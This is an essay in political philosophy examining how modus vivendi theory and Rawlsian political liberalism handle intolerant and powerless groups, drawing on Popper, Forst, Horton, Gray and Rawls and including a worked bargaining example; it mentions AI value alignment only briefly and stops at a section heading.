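# How pluralist political theories treat the intolerant, and what follows for AI refusals

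## The problem of limits to toleration

Toleration means putting up with beliefs or conduct that one objects to and could hinder. It became a central idea of European political philosophy during the religious conflicts that followed the Reformation, when rulers had to choose between fighting a rival faith and living beside it. Baruch Spinoza, Pierre Bayle and John Locke published major defences of it between 1670 and 1689. People now also apply the idea to political movements, sexual morals and the customs of minorities.

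Any society that relies on toleration has to decide how to treat the intolerant, the usual philosophical term for people who would deny others the freedom they themselves enjoy. Examples include a sect that wants the state to outlaw every other sect and a party that plans to abolish elections once it has won one. Tolerating such groups may give them the means to end toleration, but refusing to tolerate them looks much like the intolerance that the society claims to reject. Three theories of how people with opposed values can live together (modus vivendi, political liberalism and agonism) offer different responses to this problem, largely because they differ in their accounts of what holds such people together.

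### The parts of toleration

In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Toleration*, Rainer Forst divides the concept into a reason to object, a reason to accept and a point of rejection. The reviewer of his book *Toleration in Conflict* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews expected little disagreement with that structure.

An example from the political theorist John Horton's *Toleration and Multiculturalism* helps show how the parts of toleration fit together. He imagines an ascetic Christian fundamentalist who believes that homosexuality is a sin, and a secular gay hedonist who claims the same rights to marry, adopt and work as anyone else and regards her as narrow-minded and repressed. She objects to how he lives. Without that objection, she would be indifferent or approving and have nothing to tolerate. She may also have reasons to leave him alone. She may value peace, doubt that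 force changes anyone's beliefs, or think that a fellow citizen is entitled to run his own life. These reasons outweigh her objection without removing it, but only up to a point. She might tolerate his relationships and campaigning, yet want the state to stop him if he tried to have her church closed. Each of them therefore sorts the other's conduct into what they agree with, what they think wrong but tolerate, and what they would want stopped.

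On the traditional conception of toleration, which Horton defends, people tolerate only what they could prohibit if they chose. Forst thinks this is too narrow, because a weak minority can be tolerant if it would not suppress others even if it had the power to. A group's weakness therefore does not show whether it is tolerant, and a tolerant group may be too weak for anyone to bother bargaining with it.

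It also matters which objections count. Suppose a racist restrains himself from acting on his racism. If toleration is a virtue, he seems to become more virtuous as the hatred he holds back grows stronger, which is absurd. Forst concludes that an objection must be reasonable in at least a minimal sense before we should ask for toleration. In *Between Domination and Justice*, he argues that the proper response to racist attacks is to work against racism, since the goal is not a society of "tolerant racists". Horton, by contrast, argues that asking his two characters for more than restraint intrudes on the integrity of their beliefs, and that a pluralism that insists on reforming people's attitudes first has already excluded many real cultures. Both positions have force, but Forst's requires someone to be able to tell a moral objection from a prejudice. The gay man in the example would call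 the Christian's objection a prejudice, and she would deny it.

### Who draws the limit

The same problem recurs, in a worse form, when people decide what should not be tolerated. A man may call a preacher intolerant because she would deny him a marriage that others may have, while she may call him intolerant if he wants the law to punish her for preaching what she believes. Whichever of them writes the law can label the other intolerant. Forst calls this the paradox of drawing the limits. Most of the classical texts on toleration contain the idea that the intolerant have no claim to it. Forst thinks this slogan is potentially dangerous because people so often call a group intolerant out of their own one-sidedness.

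Some critics, including the literary theorist Stanley Fish, whom Forst cites, go further. They argue that if every limit is an arbitrary line between "us" and "the intolerable", then drawing one is itself intolerant, and toleration ends as soon as it begins. Forst replies that they confuse refusing to put up with others at all, which denies the norm of toleration, with refusing to tolerate that denial, which defends the norm. A sect that imprisons heretics and a court that frees them both refuse to tolerate something, but it would be odd to call their refusals the same.

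This distinction seems right, and it defeats the claim that every limit on toleration is equally intolerant. It helps much less when someone has to apply it, since that person may be a rival of the group in question and may describe an ordinary opponent as an enemy of toleration. Forst accepts that toleration can be a virtue only if people can justify where they draw its limits, and he adds that the justification has to come from outside the concept of toleration.

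Augustine's change of mind shows how much depends on the grounds for setting limits to toleration. He first defended freedom of conscience on the grounds of Christian love and the belief that faith must come from within. Later, during the schism between Catholics and Donatists, he decided that the same grounds could make force a duty where nothing else would save a soul. In *Toleration and Democracy*, Forst (2014) finds that citizens of democracies still dispute where the limits lie, what toleration means, and whether it is good at all.

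### Popper's paradox

The most quoted statement of the problem is in a note to the philosopher Karl Popper's *The Open Society And Its Enemies* (1945). Popper argues that if a society extends tolerance without limit, even to the intolerant, and will not defend itself against them, they will destroy the tolerant and tolerance too. He discusses two related puzzles in the same note. Freedom without any restraint leaves the bully free to enslave the meek, and a majority may vote to be ruled by a tyrant.

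In his paradox of tolerance, Popper argued that suppressing intolerant views would be most unwise "as long as we can counter them by rational argument" and public opinion can keep them in check. He wanted society to claim a right to suppress, by force if need be, but to reserve it for movements that refuse argument altogether, forbidding their followers to listen to it and teaching them to answer with "fists or pistols". People often cite the paradox as a case for silencing intolerant views, but Popper's condition rules out any such general policy.

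Two recent readings rely on that condition. Victoria University of Wellington's *What Karl Popper can teach modern New Zealanders* (2019) presents Popper as open to all kinds of ideas and opposed only to violent attempts to stop debate. Yascha Mounk, in *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant*, argues that Popper did not advocate censorship, and points out that he introduced the paradox in a single note and barely returned to it.

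Both readings correct a common mistake, but the end of the passage is harsher than either allows. There Popper says that any movement "preaching intolerance" places itself outside the law, and that the law should treat incitement to intolerance and persecution as a crime, like incitement to murder or to reviving the slave trade. But a movement can preach intolerance without using violence. Popper may have meant only preaching that argument can no longer check, but the note does not make this clear, so anyone who appeals to "Popper's paradox" has to choose between a narrow test (violence and the refusal of argument) and a wider one (advocacy).

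Popper's solution was to demand a government that tolerates everyone who is prepared to reciprocate. This principle is sensible, but it leaves open what counts as failing to reciprocate, since a person might do so in thought, speech or deed. John Rawls later set a more lenient rule, under which a just society tolerates even the intolerant until they endanger its liberties. Several post-war constitutions were stricter and adopted militant democracy, the legal restriction of parties or movements that would use democratic freedoms to end democracy.

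### What holds a divided society together

On the modus vivendi view, the parties are bound by a settlement that each accepts because it prefers it to continued conflict. The term also names the theory that politics should aim at such settlements. The parties need not share a reason for keeping the settlement or think well of one another. Forst's historical example is the Augsburg peace of 1555, between religious groups of roughly equal power. The standard objection, which Rawls pressed, is that such a peace lasts only as long as the balance of power, because a side that grows stronger may see no reason to stay tolerant. Horton answers that Rawls understood the idea too narrowly. In his view, people who strike a bargain also draw on moral beliefs, such as that they should keep agreements even when they could break them with impunity, and that there are ways nobody should treat other people.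 These beliefs make the bond stronger than a truce but also harder to predict, and Horton admits that theorists can say little in advance about the terms a particular negotiation will produce.

Rawls sought something steadier than a settlement in his theory of political liberalism. It holds that political power is legitimate when it rests on principles that all reasonable citizens can accept despite their different comprehensive doctrines, his term for religious, moral or philosophical views that cover much of life. Society is united by an overlapping consensus, in which a Catholic, a Muslim and an atheist support the same political principles, each from within their own doctrine. Because each has a moral reason to support these principles, none should drop them when their side gains power. Forst describes a similar relation in his respect conception of toleration, where citizens who differ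 deeply on how to live still recognise one another as moral and political equals and look for norms that favour no single community. This requires more of people than a settlement does. Horton's fundamentalist would have to support her neighbour's equal liberty as a matter of fairness, even if she had the votes to take it away.

Agonists think such a consensus hides conflicts that will not go away. The best-known advocate of agonism, the Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe, treats lasting conflict as a normal part of politics. She wants citizens to treat their opponents as adversaries, whose right to take part they accept, rather than as enemies, whose right to take part they deny. Adversaries share what she calls a "conflictual consensus", in which they are all committed to liberty and equality but disagree about what these mean. A socialist and a conservative, for example, may both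 profess equality and never agree on what it requires of a tax system. On this account, society holds together when people can pursue such disputes through elections and public argument, and those who lose can try again.

### Being outside, and what exclusion means

Each of these bonds leaves some people outside it, for different reasons. Someone may be outside because of his beliefs. He thinks that members of another faith should not have equal rights, yet he pays his taxes, obeys the law and leaves them alone. Someone else may be outside because of her conduct. She breaks up their meetings or burns their buildings, whatever she believes about their rights. A group may also be outside because it lacks power. It threatens nobody and would gladly live on equal terms, but the stronger parties can reach a settlement without it. Only belief and conduct bear on intolerance. Popper's condition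 is mainly about conduct, while his remark about preaching falls somewhere between conduct and belief, and much of the confusion about the paradox comes from switching between the two.

People who lack power may still enjoy a good deal of toleration, which makes their lack of power easy to overlook. Under what Forst calls the permission conception, an authority lets a minority live by its beliefs provided that the minority accepts an inferior place. His example is the Edict of Nantes of 1598. Horton gives the modern example of many Islamic states, which allow Christians and Jews to practise their religion but sometimes deny them the same social or political rights as Muslims. He regards this as consistent with toleration so long as the burdens stay within broad limits, though he does not think anyone can specify those limits.

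"Exclusion" is just as loose a word. Forst remarks that finding something intolerable still leaves open what one may do about it, and in practice people use the word for at least four things:

- Others owe the person no justification. They need not show that laws or policies are acceptable from his point of view.
- He loses a say. The state bars his party from the ballot, for example, or bars him from office.
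- He loses legal rights, such as freedom of speech or assembly, or his liberty.
- The parties to a settlement leave him out of the bargain, and fix its terms without regard to what he would accept.

A person can be excluded in one of these senses without being excluded in the others. A citizen who is owed no justification may still vote, publish and stand for office. A court may ban a party but leave its members free to say what they like. A minority left out of a bargain may still receive secure rights under it. Disapproval need not lead to exclusion in any of these senses. Horton observes that someone who believes adultery is wicked is unlikely to think it a reason for taking away an adulterer's vote. We therefore learn very little from the claim that a theory "excludes the intolerant" until we know which people are meant and what they stand to lose.

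Developers of AI systems face the same problem, because a system that serves people with opposed values needs a rule for users who reject coexistence. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel asked whether anyone can align AI with human values without some people imposing their views on others. A user who rejects coexistence will regard any limit on the system's help as such an imposition.

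## Modus vivendi: those who refuse peace and those too weak to bargain

People who want to live in peace often disagree about what justice requires, and theorists of modus vivendi think that a political settlement should not depend on resolving that disagreement. The British political philosopher John Gray, in *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), holds that to live together people need common institutions "in which many forms of life can coexist", but not common values. A settlement on such institutions can include many people whom a more demanding theory would shut out. It can still leave out parties who would rather win than settle, and parties so weak that nobody needs their agreement.

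### The case for settling

Gray relies on value pluralism, the view that humans can live well in many different ways, some of which cannot be ranked against each other. His examples include a professional soldier and a carer in a leprosy hospital, whose lives meet different human needs and cannot be combined without loss. If he is right, two people can condemn each other's way of life without either being mistaken, and further argument may never bring them closer.

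Gray thinks that views of fairness follow from views of the good, whereas many liberals reply that people who disagree about the good life can still agree about fairness. He observes that the communities in conflict in Israel and Ulster may claim to invoke the same principles of justice, yet they reach opposed judgements about what is just where they live. A single principle can also support conflicting claims. One family claims land because it was unjustly taken from its ancestors, another claims the same land because it has worked it for generations, and both claims are just. Gray thinks there is more than one right way to settle such a case, so a political compromise is possible that neither side has to regard as a defeat for justice.

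John Horton defends modus vivendi without relying on value pluralism. In a paper on Gray, Horton notes that many ways of life reject value pluralism, so Gray ends up resting his case on a contested philosophical theory, much as the defenders of liberal justice do. This is a strong objection, because a believer who thinks her church has the whole truth about how to live can make peace with heretics but cannot agree that heresy may be just as good a life. Horton starts instead from people's need or desire to live together despite such conflicts. In *Political legitimacy and modus vivendi*, Horton (2018) stresses that a settlement is never better than second best for anyone in it, and he has constitutions and basic institutions in mind more than single deals. Parties to such a settlement accept its institutions' decisions as authoritative but remain free to think them wrong.

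Two other theorists want more from a settlement than Horton does. David McCabe, in *Modus Vivendi Liberalism* (2010), shares Gray's value pluralism and, by Horton's account, defends an unequivocally liberal version of the theory. Gray is vaguer about how liberal his own version is, and Horton denies that a modus vivendi has to be liberal at all. Fabian Wendt starts from the claim that consensus on justice is impossible, but he thinks a theory that settles for any status quo is too unattractive to be an ideal. According to Thomas Fossen's *Modus Vivendi Beyond the Social Contract* (2017), Wendt proposes an "ambitious peace", in which every freely associated group may live by its conscience without outside interference.

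Fossen interprets all these theorists as putting peace before justice, and he finds three arguments for this in their work. Peace is easier to reach than agreement on justice, no single conception of justice is valid for everyone, and people who insist on full justice may destroy the peace they have. The last argument would be the strongest if true, because it would give even a convinced egalitarian a reason to settle. Fossen objects that modus vivendi theorists have done little to show that political order is so fragile. His objection is stronger for a stable democracy than for a country coming out of a civil war, where the argument is most plausible. Horton, however, does not treat peace as a supreme good. He says that people need not pursue it whatever the sacrifice, so they are free to refuse a settlement they find intolerable.

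### Why illiberal parties can join

A party to a modus vivendi does not have to accept it for good reasons. Enzo Rossi's definition in *Modus Vivendi, Consensus, and (Realist) Liberal Legitimacy* (2010) includes the condition that at least one party, and typically most of them, take part for prudential reasons or for reasons incompatible with a liberal conception of citizenship. Someone who thinks that heretics deserve fewer rights cannot honestly join the overlapping consensus that Rawls wanted, but she can keep a treaty with them. For the heretics, a treaty kept out of prudence may be much better than none.

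The terms of the settlement can also be illiberal. The New York Review of Books' review of *Two Faces of Liberalism* quotes Gray speaking well of Singapore, where people may believe and practise any religion but may not proselytise. He suggests that the ban may partly explain why Singapore has avoided religious strife better than some liberal regimes. Horton likewise allows that where Islam is the dominant belief system, Islamic ideas can properly shape what counts as legitimate government, without everyone there having to be a Muslim. Such terms still burden some groups more than others. Singapore's ban restricts a faith that regards preaching as a duty far more than one that seeks no converts.

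Horton thinks that some non-liberal regimes are legitimate and others are not. In a note to his paper on Gray, he concedes that modus vivendi implies limits too, since any remotely plausible way of dealing with deep disagreement will have some. But he denies that this puts the theory in the same position as Rawls's liberalism, because what matters is where people draw the limits and how. To assess that reply, we need to know who ends up outside a modus vivendi and why.

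### A bargaining example

The political philosopher Gerald Gaus, whom Rossi quotes, defines a modus vivendi as an arrangement that promotes the interests of both parties but gives neither everything it wants. On his account, how they divide the gains depends crucially on their relative power, and each keeps to the arrangement only while it thinks that it could not get a better deal, or that a better deal is not worth the effort.

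Two groups, A and B, contest a benefit worth 100, such as the revenues of a province. A war would destroy 40 of it. Each side has an even chance of winning the remaining 60, so each expects 30 from fighting. These two amounts form the disagreement point, which is what each party can expect without a settlement. Peace saves the other 40, and if A and B split it equally, each gets 30 plus 20, or 50.

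Now suppose that A also wants to suppress B's religion and values doing so at 50. If A wins, it gains 60 plus 50, or 110, so with an even chance of winning it expects 55 from war. B still expects 30. Fighting is now worth 85 to the two of them together, so peace offers a gain of only 15. An equal split of the gain gives A 62.5 and B 37.5. A's intolerance has therefore cost B 12.5, even though A has not attacked or suppressed anyone. The same calculation for other values gives these results:

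| Value A puts on suppressing B | A expects from war | B expects from war | Joint gain from peace | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 55 | 45 |
| 50 | 55 | 30 | 15 | 62.5 | 37.5 |
| 80 | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| 100 | 80 | 30 | −10 | none | none |

A's share rises with its intolerance until its intolerance reaches 80. At that point A expects 70 from war and B expects 30, which add up to the whole benefit of 100. Above 80, no division can satisfy both sides, so the bargain fails.

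A third group, C, wants only to live on equal terms with the others. It has no army and no allies, and A and B would lose nothing if it refused to cooperate, so they have no reason to offer it anything for its agreement. They can divide the whole 100 between themselves, and C may get 0. In this example, a moderately intolerant group gets better terms than a tolerant one of the same strength, an extremely intolerant group makes a settlement impossible, and a tolerant but powerless group is left out of the bargain.

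These results depend on the benefit being divisible, unlike a holy site that both sides claim whole. They also depend on the settlement forbidding suppression, so that A can suppress B only by winning a war. Both sides must care only about expected amounts, measure them in the same units and know what the other side wants. If B could not check how much A wanted to suppress it, A would have a reason to exaggerate its hatred. The equal split is only one possible rule. A different rule would change the shares but not the limit of 80, which depends only on the combined value of war to both sides.

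The assumption about suppression matters most for C, because C cannot enforce it. Suppose A has nothing against B but values suppressing C at 10, and can suppress C only by winning a war or with B's permission in a settlement. A now expects 35 from war, and B expects 30. If the settlement protects C, A and B have 100 to divide, and an equal split of the gain over war leaves B with 47.5. If the settlement lets A suppress C, peace is worth 110 to the two of them, and B gets 52.5. B therefore gains 5 by letting A suppress C, even though B has no quarrel with C.

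### Parties who prefer victory

A party above the limit of 80 resembles the warrior in Roger Hausheer's objection to Gray. In his review of Gray's book, *Imperial tendency lurking in liberalism*, Hausheer imagined a member of a warrior class who would rather dominate others, or go down fighting, than coexist peacefully. Gray can offer this warrior common institutions, but the warrior has no interest in them.

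Horton accepts that a modus vivendi may be unattainable with such people. He says that those who clearly refuse to be party to the arrangement remain outside it, and that it has no valid claims on them. The uncomfortable consequence is that no agreement forbids the warrior from attacking or limits what the others may do in return. Fossen quotes Horton's remark that once parties stop accepting a modus vivendi, "either renegotiation or coercion are pretty much the only options".

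Whether the warrior is outside the settlement depends on how he ranks victory, with its risks, against the best terms he could get, and that ranking can change while his beliefs stay the same. In the example, a party that values suppression at 100 will not settle if war destroys 40. If war destroyed 60, A would expect 70 from fighting and B would expect 20, so the two could settle with 10 to spare. A change in relative strength can have the opposite effect. If war destroys 40 but A's chance of winning rises to four in five, A will not settle if it values suppression at more than 50. A group may therefore move in or out of the settlement because of a new weapon or a rise in its birth rate, even though its creed stays the same. This is why Rawls objects that a modus vivendi is unstable.

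Horton says people may accept a modus vivendi for many kinds of reason, but not because of serious direct threats, which are coercive in intent and lead to tyranny or oppression. On this test, a settlement in which A gets 62.5 might not be a modus vivendi, since B gives up the extra 12.5 only because A would otherwise fight. But B's own share also depends on its ability to fight, as do the shares in any peace between armed rivals. Horton admits that there are considerable grey areas about what counts as coercive. To condemn A's threat and excuse B's, we would have to say that B is entitled to practise its religion and that A is not entitled to stop it. That is reasonable, but it is a judgement about justice, which the parties were supposed to be able to do without.

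It can also be hard to tell who is refusing peace. Hausheer points out that what one group sees as peaceful coexistence, another will see as interference or intrusion. A party that rejects an offer of 37.5 may be rejecting every possible settlement, or it may only want 50. Its opponent has an interest in saying that the party wants war.

Governments have the same interest. Fossen cites an early 2011 speech in which Hosni Mubarak, facing crowds trying to topple his regime, told Egyptians to choose between chaos and stability. Violence did follow, but Fossen attributes much of it to the regime's own campaign of intimidation. He argues that modus vivendi theorists are badly placed to see this because they start with a conflict among social groups and then introduce political authority as the remedy. If the authorities are a party to the conflict, the people they call enemies of peace may be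 objecting only to the authorities' terms.

### The party nobody needs

C is a different problem because it has not refused anything. Some modus vivendi theorists handle such cases by setting conditions on the content of a settlement, and others by setting conditions on how the people under it come to accept it. Each condition has to give A and B a reason to include C, and if that reason rests on a moral principle, A and B may not share it.

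Gray thinks that there are universal human evils as well as many goods, that some ways of life do not allow people to live well, and that some regimes are thoroughly illegitimate. Nathan Cockram (2021), in *A counter-enlightenment of the present*, collects the passages in which Gray turns this into a minimum standard for regimes. A regime must protect the interests without which people cannot have a worthwhile life, and it is illegitimate to the extent that its survival depends on systematic injury to a wide range of them. This standard would condemn A and B if they could keep their settlement going only by enslaving C, but it would not obviously entitle C to a share of the 100 or to a vote. Read literally, it also fits C badly, because A and B could mistreat a powerless C even when their settlement did not depend on it. Gray could easily fix the wording by condemning the injury whether or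 not the regime needs it.

The political theorist Matt Sleat has a more basic objection, which Cockram quotes and largely accepts. Gray admits that nobody can draw up a final list of human rights, since the evils people need protection from change over time. Sleat infers that choosing which rights to add or drop will itself be a political dispute in which Gray has to take sides. Gray answers that his standards are minimal and are "not liberal values writ large". He has a point, since people who quarrel over marriage or blasphemy may well agree that torture is evil, and that agreement is much narrower than a shared theory of justice. But C needs A to accept that torture matters when C is the victim, and A may agree that torture is evil yet deny that it matters in C's case.

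Wendt's ambitious peace would give C much more. If every freely associated group may live by its conscience, then so may C, however weak it is. But Fossen reports that Wendt himself admits this kind of peace requires a moral consensus, because the claim that people should abide by norms that tolerate moral disagreement is itself moral. Wendt calls this commitment second-order and denies that it is a conception of justice. Fossen sees no reason not to count it as one, or to think that Wendt's distinction between a group's internal and external affairs is less contentious than the principles Wendt wants to avoid. The example supports Fossen, because A stops suppressing B in return for something B can offer, and C has nothing to offer.

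Horton prefers not to fix an arrangement's content in advance, and asks whether those subject to it accept it. In a passage that Fossen quotes, Horton says that a peace preserved entirely by suppression or tyranny, or by excluding or even eliminating those who do not accept it, is not a modus vivendi. This condition could protect C, depending on whose acceptance counts. If broad acceptance is enough, A and B can supply it without C. If every group has to accept, C gains a veto, and A and B have a reason to offer it something. But that veto would come from a rule that everyone subject to an arrangement has a say in it, not from C's bargaining power, and A and B might reject that rule.

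Horton does not require unanimity, since no political regime has ever had it. He suggests looking at what people do as well as what they say. People who take part in normal politics, enjoy the benefits of the arrangement and use its courts give evidence that they accept its authority, whatever they may claim. Only those whose conduct openly dissociates them from the political order fall outside it, and private reservations are not enough. This test is sensible for a citizen who complains about the constitution but still relies on it in court. It works much less well for a small minority with nowhere else to go, which will probably use whatever courts it has and avoid trouble. By Horton's test, that minority will then look like a willing party to a settlement that gives it almost nothing.

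Horton could reply that submission out of fear or hopelessness is not real acceptance. Fossen thinks Horton would then need a standard for telling the two apart. Hobbes also based peace on acceptance, yet he thought an agreement made out of fear was valid. Fossen finds that Horton moves back and forth between acceptance, which is a fact about people's attitudes, and acceptability, which is a judgement about what they have reason to put up with. Horton knows that the standard is hard to specify and wants to leave it to the participants, but in C's case the only participants with any influence are A and B.

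Rossi argues that a plain ban on coercion would not be enough to guarantee that people's consent is free both now and in the future, because intolerant outlooks might become more popular and the balance of power might change with them. A ban strong enough to protect consent in those conditions would need moral commitments as demanding as those in Rawls's idea of a reasonable citizen, and the settlement would lose the inclusiveness that made it attractive. Rossi directs this argument at theorists who want to base liberal legitimacy on consent. Horton replies that he does not tie modus vivendi to liberalism and so need not worry about Rossi's conclusion.

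That reply clears Horton of inconsistency, but it does not help C, whose difficulty has little to do with liberalism. C needs a reason why its refusal should count at all. Horton says that a modus vivendi requires people to address the fundamental concerns of "those with whom one wants or needs to live peaceably". A and B do not need to live peaceably with C, so Horton's requirement covers C only if they want to. They may well want to, since real people have consciences, and Horton has always said that moral beliefs help hold a settlement together. But C then depends on their goodwill, much like the minorities in Forst's permission conception.

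The British philosopher Bernard Williams offered the weak a claim on the strong that does not depend on the strong's goodwill. He thought securing peace was the first political question because people have to solve it before any other. His basic legitimation demand, as Horton quotes it, arises when one party coerces another and also claims that the other would be wrong to fight back. The coercing party is then claiming more than superior force, and so owes the other a justification. If A and B tax C, keep it off the best land and call its members criminals when they resist, they must be able to tell C why resistance would be wrong, however weak C is.

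This seems the most promising of the replies, because it starts from something A and B assert and does not require them to think of C as an equal. But they can still drop the claim and treat C as a conquered enemy, without pretending that its members have any duty to submit. If they do offer a justification, such as that C's inferior rank is an ancient custom, we also need to know what would make it good enough. Horton takes the demand to mean that a legitimate settlement must at least aspire to include everyone, which falls short of a right to inclusion. He also suspects that Williams believed only a liberal regime could be legitimate in modern conditions, a view Horton deeply doubts. If Williams did believe this, and was right, C would have strong protection, but only because A and B had to meet a liberal standard.

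Fossen concludes that modus vivendi theory is an unstable position between Rawls and Hobbes. If any stable order counts as a modus vivendi, the theory gives no grounds for objecting to a peace that leaves C with nothing. If the peace has to meet further conditions, the theory's defenders have to argue about justice after all. He suggests reinterpreting a modus vivendi from the point of view of each person in it, who has to ask "what can I live with?" The members of C could then say that they have no modus vivendi even when there is no fighting. Fossen acknowledges that this approach does not tell anyone how to make that judgement. It also gives A and B no new reason to listen to C.

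His dilemma is slightly too simple, because moral agreement comes in degrees. A rule against enslaving or starving anyone demands much less of A than a commitment to treat B and C as free and equal citizens, and Horton is right that a theory with limits need not have Rawls's limits. But a rule that protects C also changes who is excluded from the settlement. The version of A that values suppressing C at 10, for example, is happy to live in peace with B. On Gaus's definition it is an ideal party to a modus vivendi, since it prefers settlement to war and will keep the terms for as long as they benefit it. If it insists on suppressing C, a rule that protects C excludes it, even though it never wanted to fight anyone able to fight back.

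## Political liberalism: those who reject fair terms between equals

A theory that guarantees everyone equal standing has to exclude people who refuse to grant it to others, even if they are willing to keep the peace. John Rawls accepted this, but he thought such people should lose much less than their opponents often want them to.

### The intolerant sect

Rawls raised the problem in an early essay and returned to it in section 35 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagines a society committed to equal liberty of conscience and a sect within it that rejects this principle. He asks whether the sect may complain if others refuse to tolerate it, under what conditions they have a right to refuse, and for what ends they may use that right.

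Rawls thinks an intolerant sect has no right to complain, because people can complain only about breaches of principles they accept. If a sect would close every other church, its members cannot appeal to equal liberty when somebody closes theirs. A believer might reply that he asks for nothing he would deny to others, since his principle is that everyone should obey God and accept the truth. Rawls answers with the original position, his thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own creed or place in society. People in that position would not let one interpretation of religious truth bind everyone, because it might not be theirs.

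Rawls thinks the tolerant may not suppress the sect merely because it has no right to complain. Citizens can object to any violation of justice, whoever the victim is, just as card players can object to cheating even when the victim is a cheat himself. Rawls concludes that the tolerant should restrict the sect's liberty only when they sincerely and with good reason believe that their own security and that of free institutions are in danger. Even then they may act only to preserve equal liberty, not to gain more liberty for themselves at the sect's expense.

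Rawls's case for this leniency is partly psychological. He expects people who benefit from a just constitution to become loyal to it over time, so a weak sect may lose its intolerance if others leave it alone. He admits that a sect may start out so strong, or grow so fast, that this does not happen. He doubts that philosophy alone can settle what to do then.

### What makes someone unreasonable

Rawls later became dissatisfied with the theory behind this argument. As Gaus explains in *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political*, he realised that it was a comprehensive doctrine, or partly one, and that he could not expect all free citizens to accept it. In *Political Liberalism*, first published in 1993, Rawls (2005) looked instead for principles that people with opposed doctrines could all accept, provided that they were reasonable.

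Political liberals use "reasonable" in a special moral sense. *Politicizing Political Liberalism* (Badano and Nuti 2024), a book that defends and revises Rawls's theory, gives two conditions. Reasonable people are willing to propose fair terms of cooperation between free and equal persons, and to keep those terms if others do. They also recognise the burdens of judgement, Rawls's term for the obstacles that keep sincere people from agreeing, and accept what these imply for politics.

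In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), Rawls explains fair terms through a criterion of reciprocity. Those who propose terms must think others could reasonably accept those terms as free and equal citizens, not as people who are dominated or manipulated. In Rawls's example, Michael Servetus could understand why Calvin wanted to burn him at the stake, but he could not reasonably have accepted Calvin's reasons as a free and equal citizen. Rawls thinks slavery, a property qualification for voting and the denial of votes to women also violate the criterion.

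A dispute about assisted dying illustrates the burdens of judgement. Two citizens read the same hard-to-interpret studies on whether patients feel pressured to die. They mean different things by "dignity". Both care about mercy and protecting the vulnerable, but they weigh them differently, partly because one nursed a dying parent and the other lives with a disability. They may never agree, though neither is stupid, ignorant or dishonest. If people can disagree in this way, neither citizen can treat a whole moral or religious outlook as a justification that everyone else ought to accept. This gives Rawls a further answer to the believer who thought his own principle was fair because it bound everyone to the truth.

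Unreasonableness can belong to a doctrine, a person or an act, and one can be unreasonable without the others being so. A doctrine is unreasonable if it rejects basic democratic freedoms, as a creed requiring the state to punish heresy does. A person is unreasonable if she will not offer others fair terms or accept that sincere people will disagree. An act is unreasonable if it treats others as less than equal, for example by trying to take away their vote. Someone may belong to a church with an unreasonable creed but ignore the unreasonable part whenever she votes. The philosopher Roberta Sala suggests that Jehovah's Witnesses can be reasonable in practice despite subscribing to an unreasonable doctrine.

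Doctrines can also change. In a 1998 letter to his editor, included in the expanded edition of *Political Liberalism*, Rawls wrote that Catholicism since the Second Vatican Council, and much of Protestantism, Judaism and Islam, could support a constitutional democracy, though he made an exception for fundamentalism.

### Why Rawls wanted more than a truce

Rawls objects to a modus vivendi partly on grounds of fairness. Suppose the two groups in the bargaining example, A and B, don't want to suppress each other and are equally strong, so each gets 50 of the 100 they are dividing. A's chance of winning a war then rises to four in five. War would destroy 40 of the 100, so A now expects 48 from fighting and B expects 12. If they split the gain from peace equally, A gets 68 and B gets 32. They remain at peace, but B gets 18 less than before, even though neither side has become less tolerant or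 changed its mind about justice.

In an overlapping consensus, A would have no claim to the extra 18, because its new strength is not a reason that B could accept as an equal. Rawls called the stability of such a consensus stability "for the right reasons", because citizens support their institutions on principle. The third group, C, gains a claim to equal treatment despite having nothing to bargain with, because A and B owe it terms that it could reasonably accept.

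Rawls thought, however, that a truce could develop into principled support for liberal ideas. In Badano and Nuti's reconstruction of his account, people may first accept toleration only because the alternative is endless civil strife, then come to value some individual rights and democratic procedures on principle, and later the idea of citizens as free and equal. Rawls thought this possible because most people hold their religious or philosophical doctrines rather loosely. They see that liberal principles benefit them and those they care about, and if they later find that these principles conflict with their doctrines, they may adjust the doctrines instead.

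This story is plausible, but people who have come to support equal liberty on principle may also stop supporting it, and then their earlier commitment no longer protects anyone. Badano and Nuti complain that Rawls never discussed in any detail what a society should do if reasonableness begins to decline.

### What the unreasonable lose and keep

Rawls thought that some people would always hold doctrines that reject democratic freedoms. In a footnote that Badano and Nuti quote, he describes the task of "containing them—like war and disease" so that they don't destroy a just political order. The comparison is alarming, though "them" refers to doctrines, not people. Rawls never said exactly what containment involves. Badano and Nuti define it as stopping such views from gaining more influence, and they favour trying milder measures before legal repression.

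Unreasonable people lose their place in the constituency of justification, the group to whom the use of political power must be justifiable. Under Rawls's principle of legitimacy, citizens may use political power only for reasons they think other citizens might reasonably accept. If a theocrat rejects a law because it lets heretics worship, his rejection does not count against the law's legitimacy. Rawls says political liberalism "does not engage" people who see politics as a struggle between friend and foe, or as a fight to win the world for the whole truth.

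They still keep their vote, their legal rights and the benefit of fair terms that they would deny to others, even though other citizens owe them no justification that they would accept from their own point of view. In a note to the same essay, Rawls says that the principles of justice, and the kinds of actions they permit, determine how far unreasonable doctrines are active and tolerated. Rejecting equality does not by itself settle what the law may do to a person.

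Much of the theory also places no limits on ordinary speech. Rawls asks judges, officials and candidates for office to fulfil a "duty of civility" by explaining their positions on basic political questions with public reasons, which citizens with different doctrines could share. A judge, for example, should not decide a constitutional case by citing scripture. The duty does not apply to churches, universities, the media or the rest of civil society, so a preacher can argue for theocracy from the pulpit. Even for officials the duty is moral, not legal, because Rawls thought a legal duty would be incompatible with freedom of speech.

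Rawls was especially reluctant to restrict political speech. Joonas Pennanen, in *Political Liberalism and the Preventive Containment of Unreasonable Beliefs and Behavior*, cites Rawls's view that suppressing even subversive advocacy always involves at least a partial suspension of democracy. Rawls would allow such suppression only in a constitutional emergency. This later position is therefore close to his earlier view of the intolerant sect, which had no grounds to complain of intolerance but kept its liberty until it became dangerous.

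### Quong on rights and unreasonable aims

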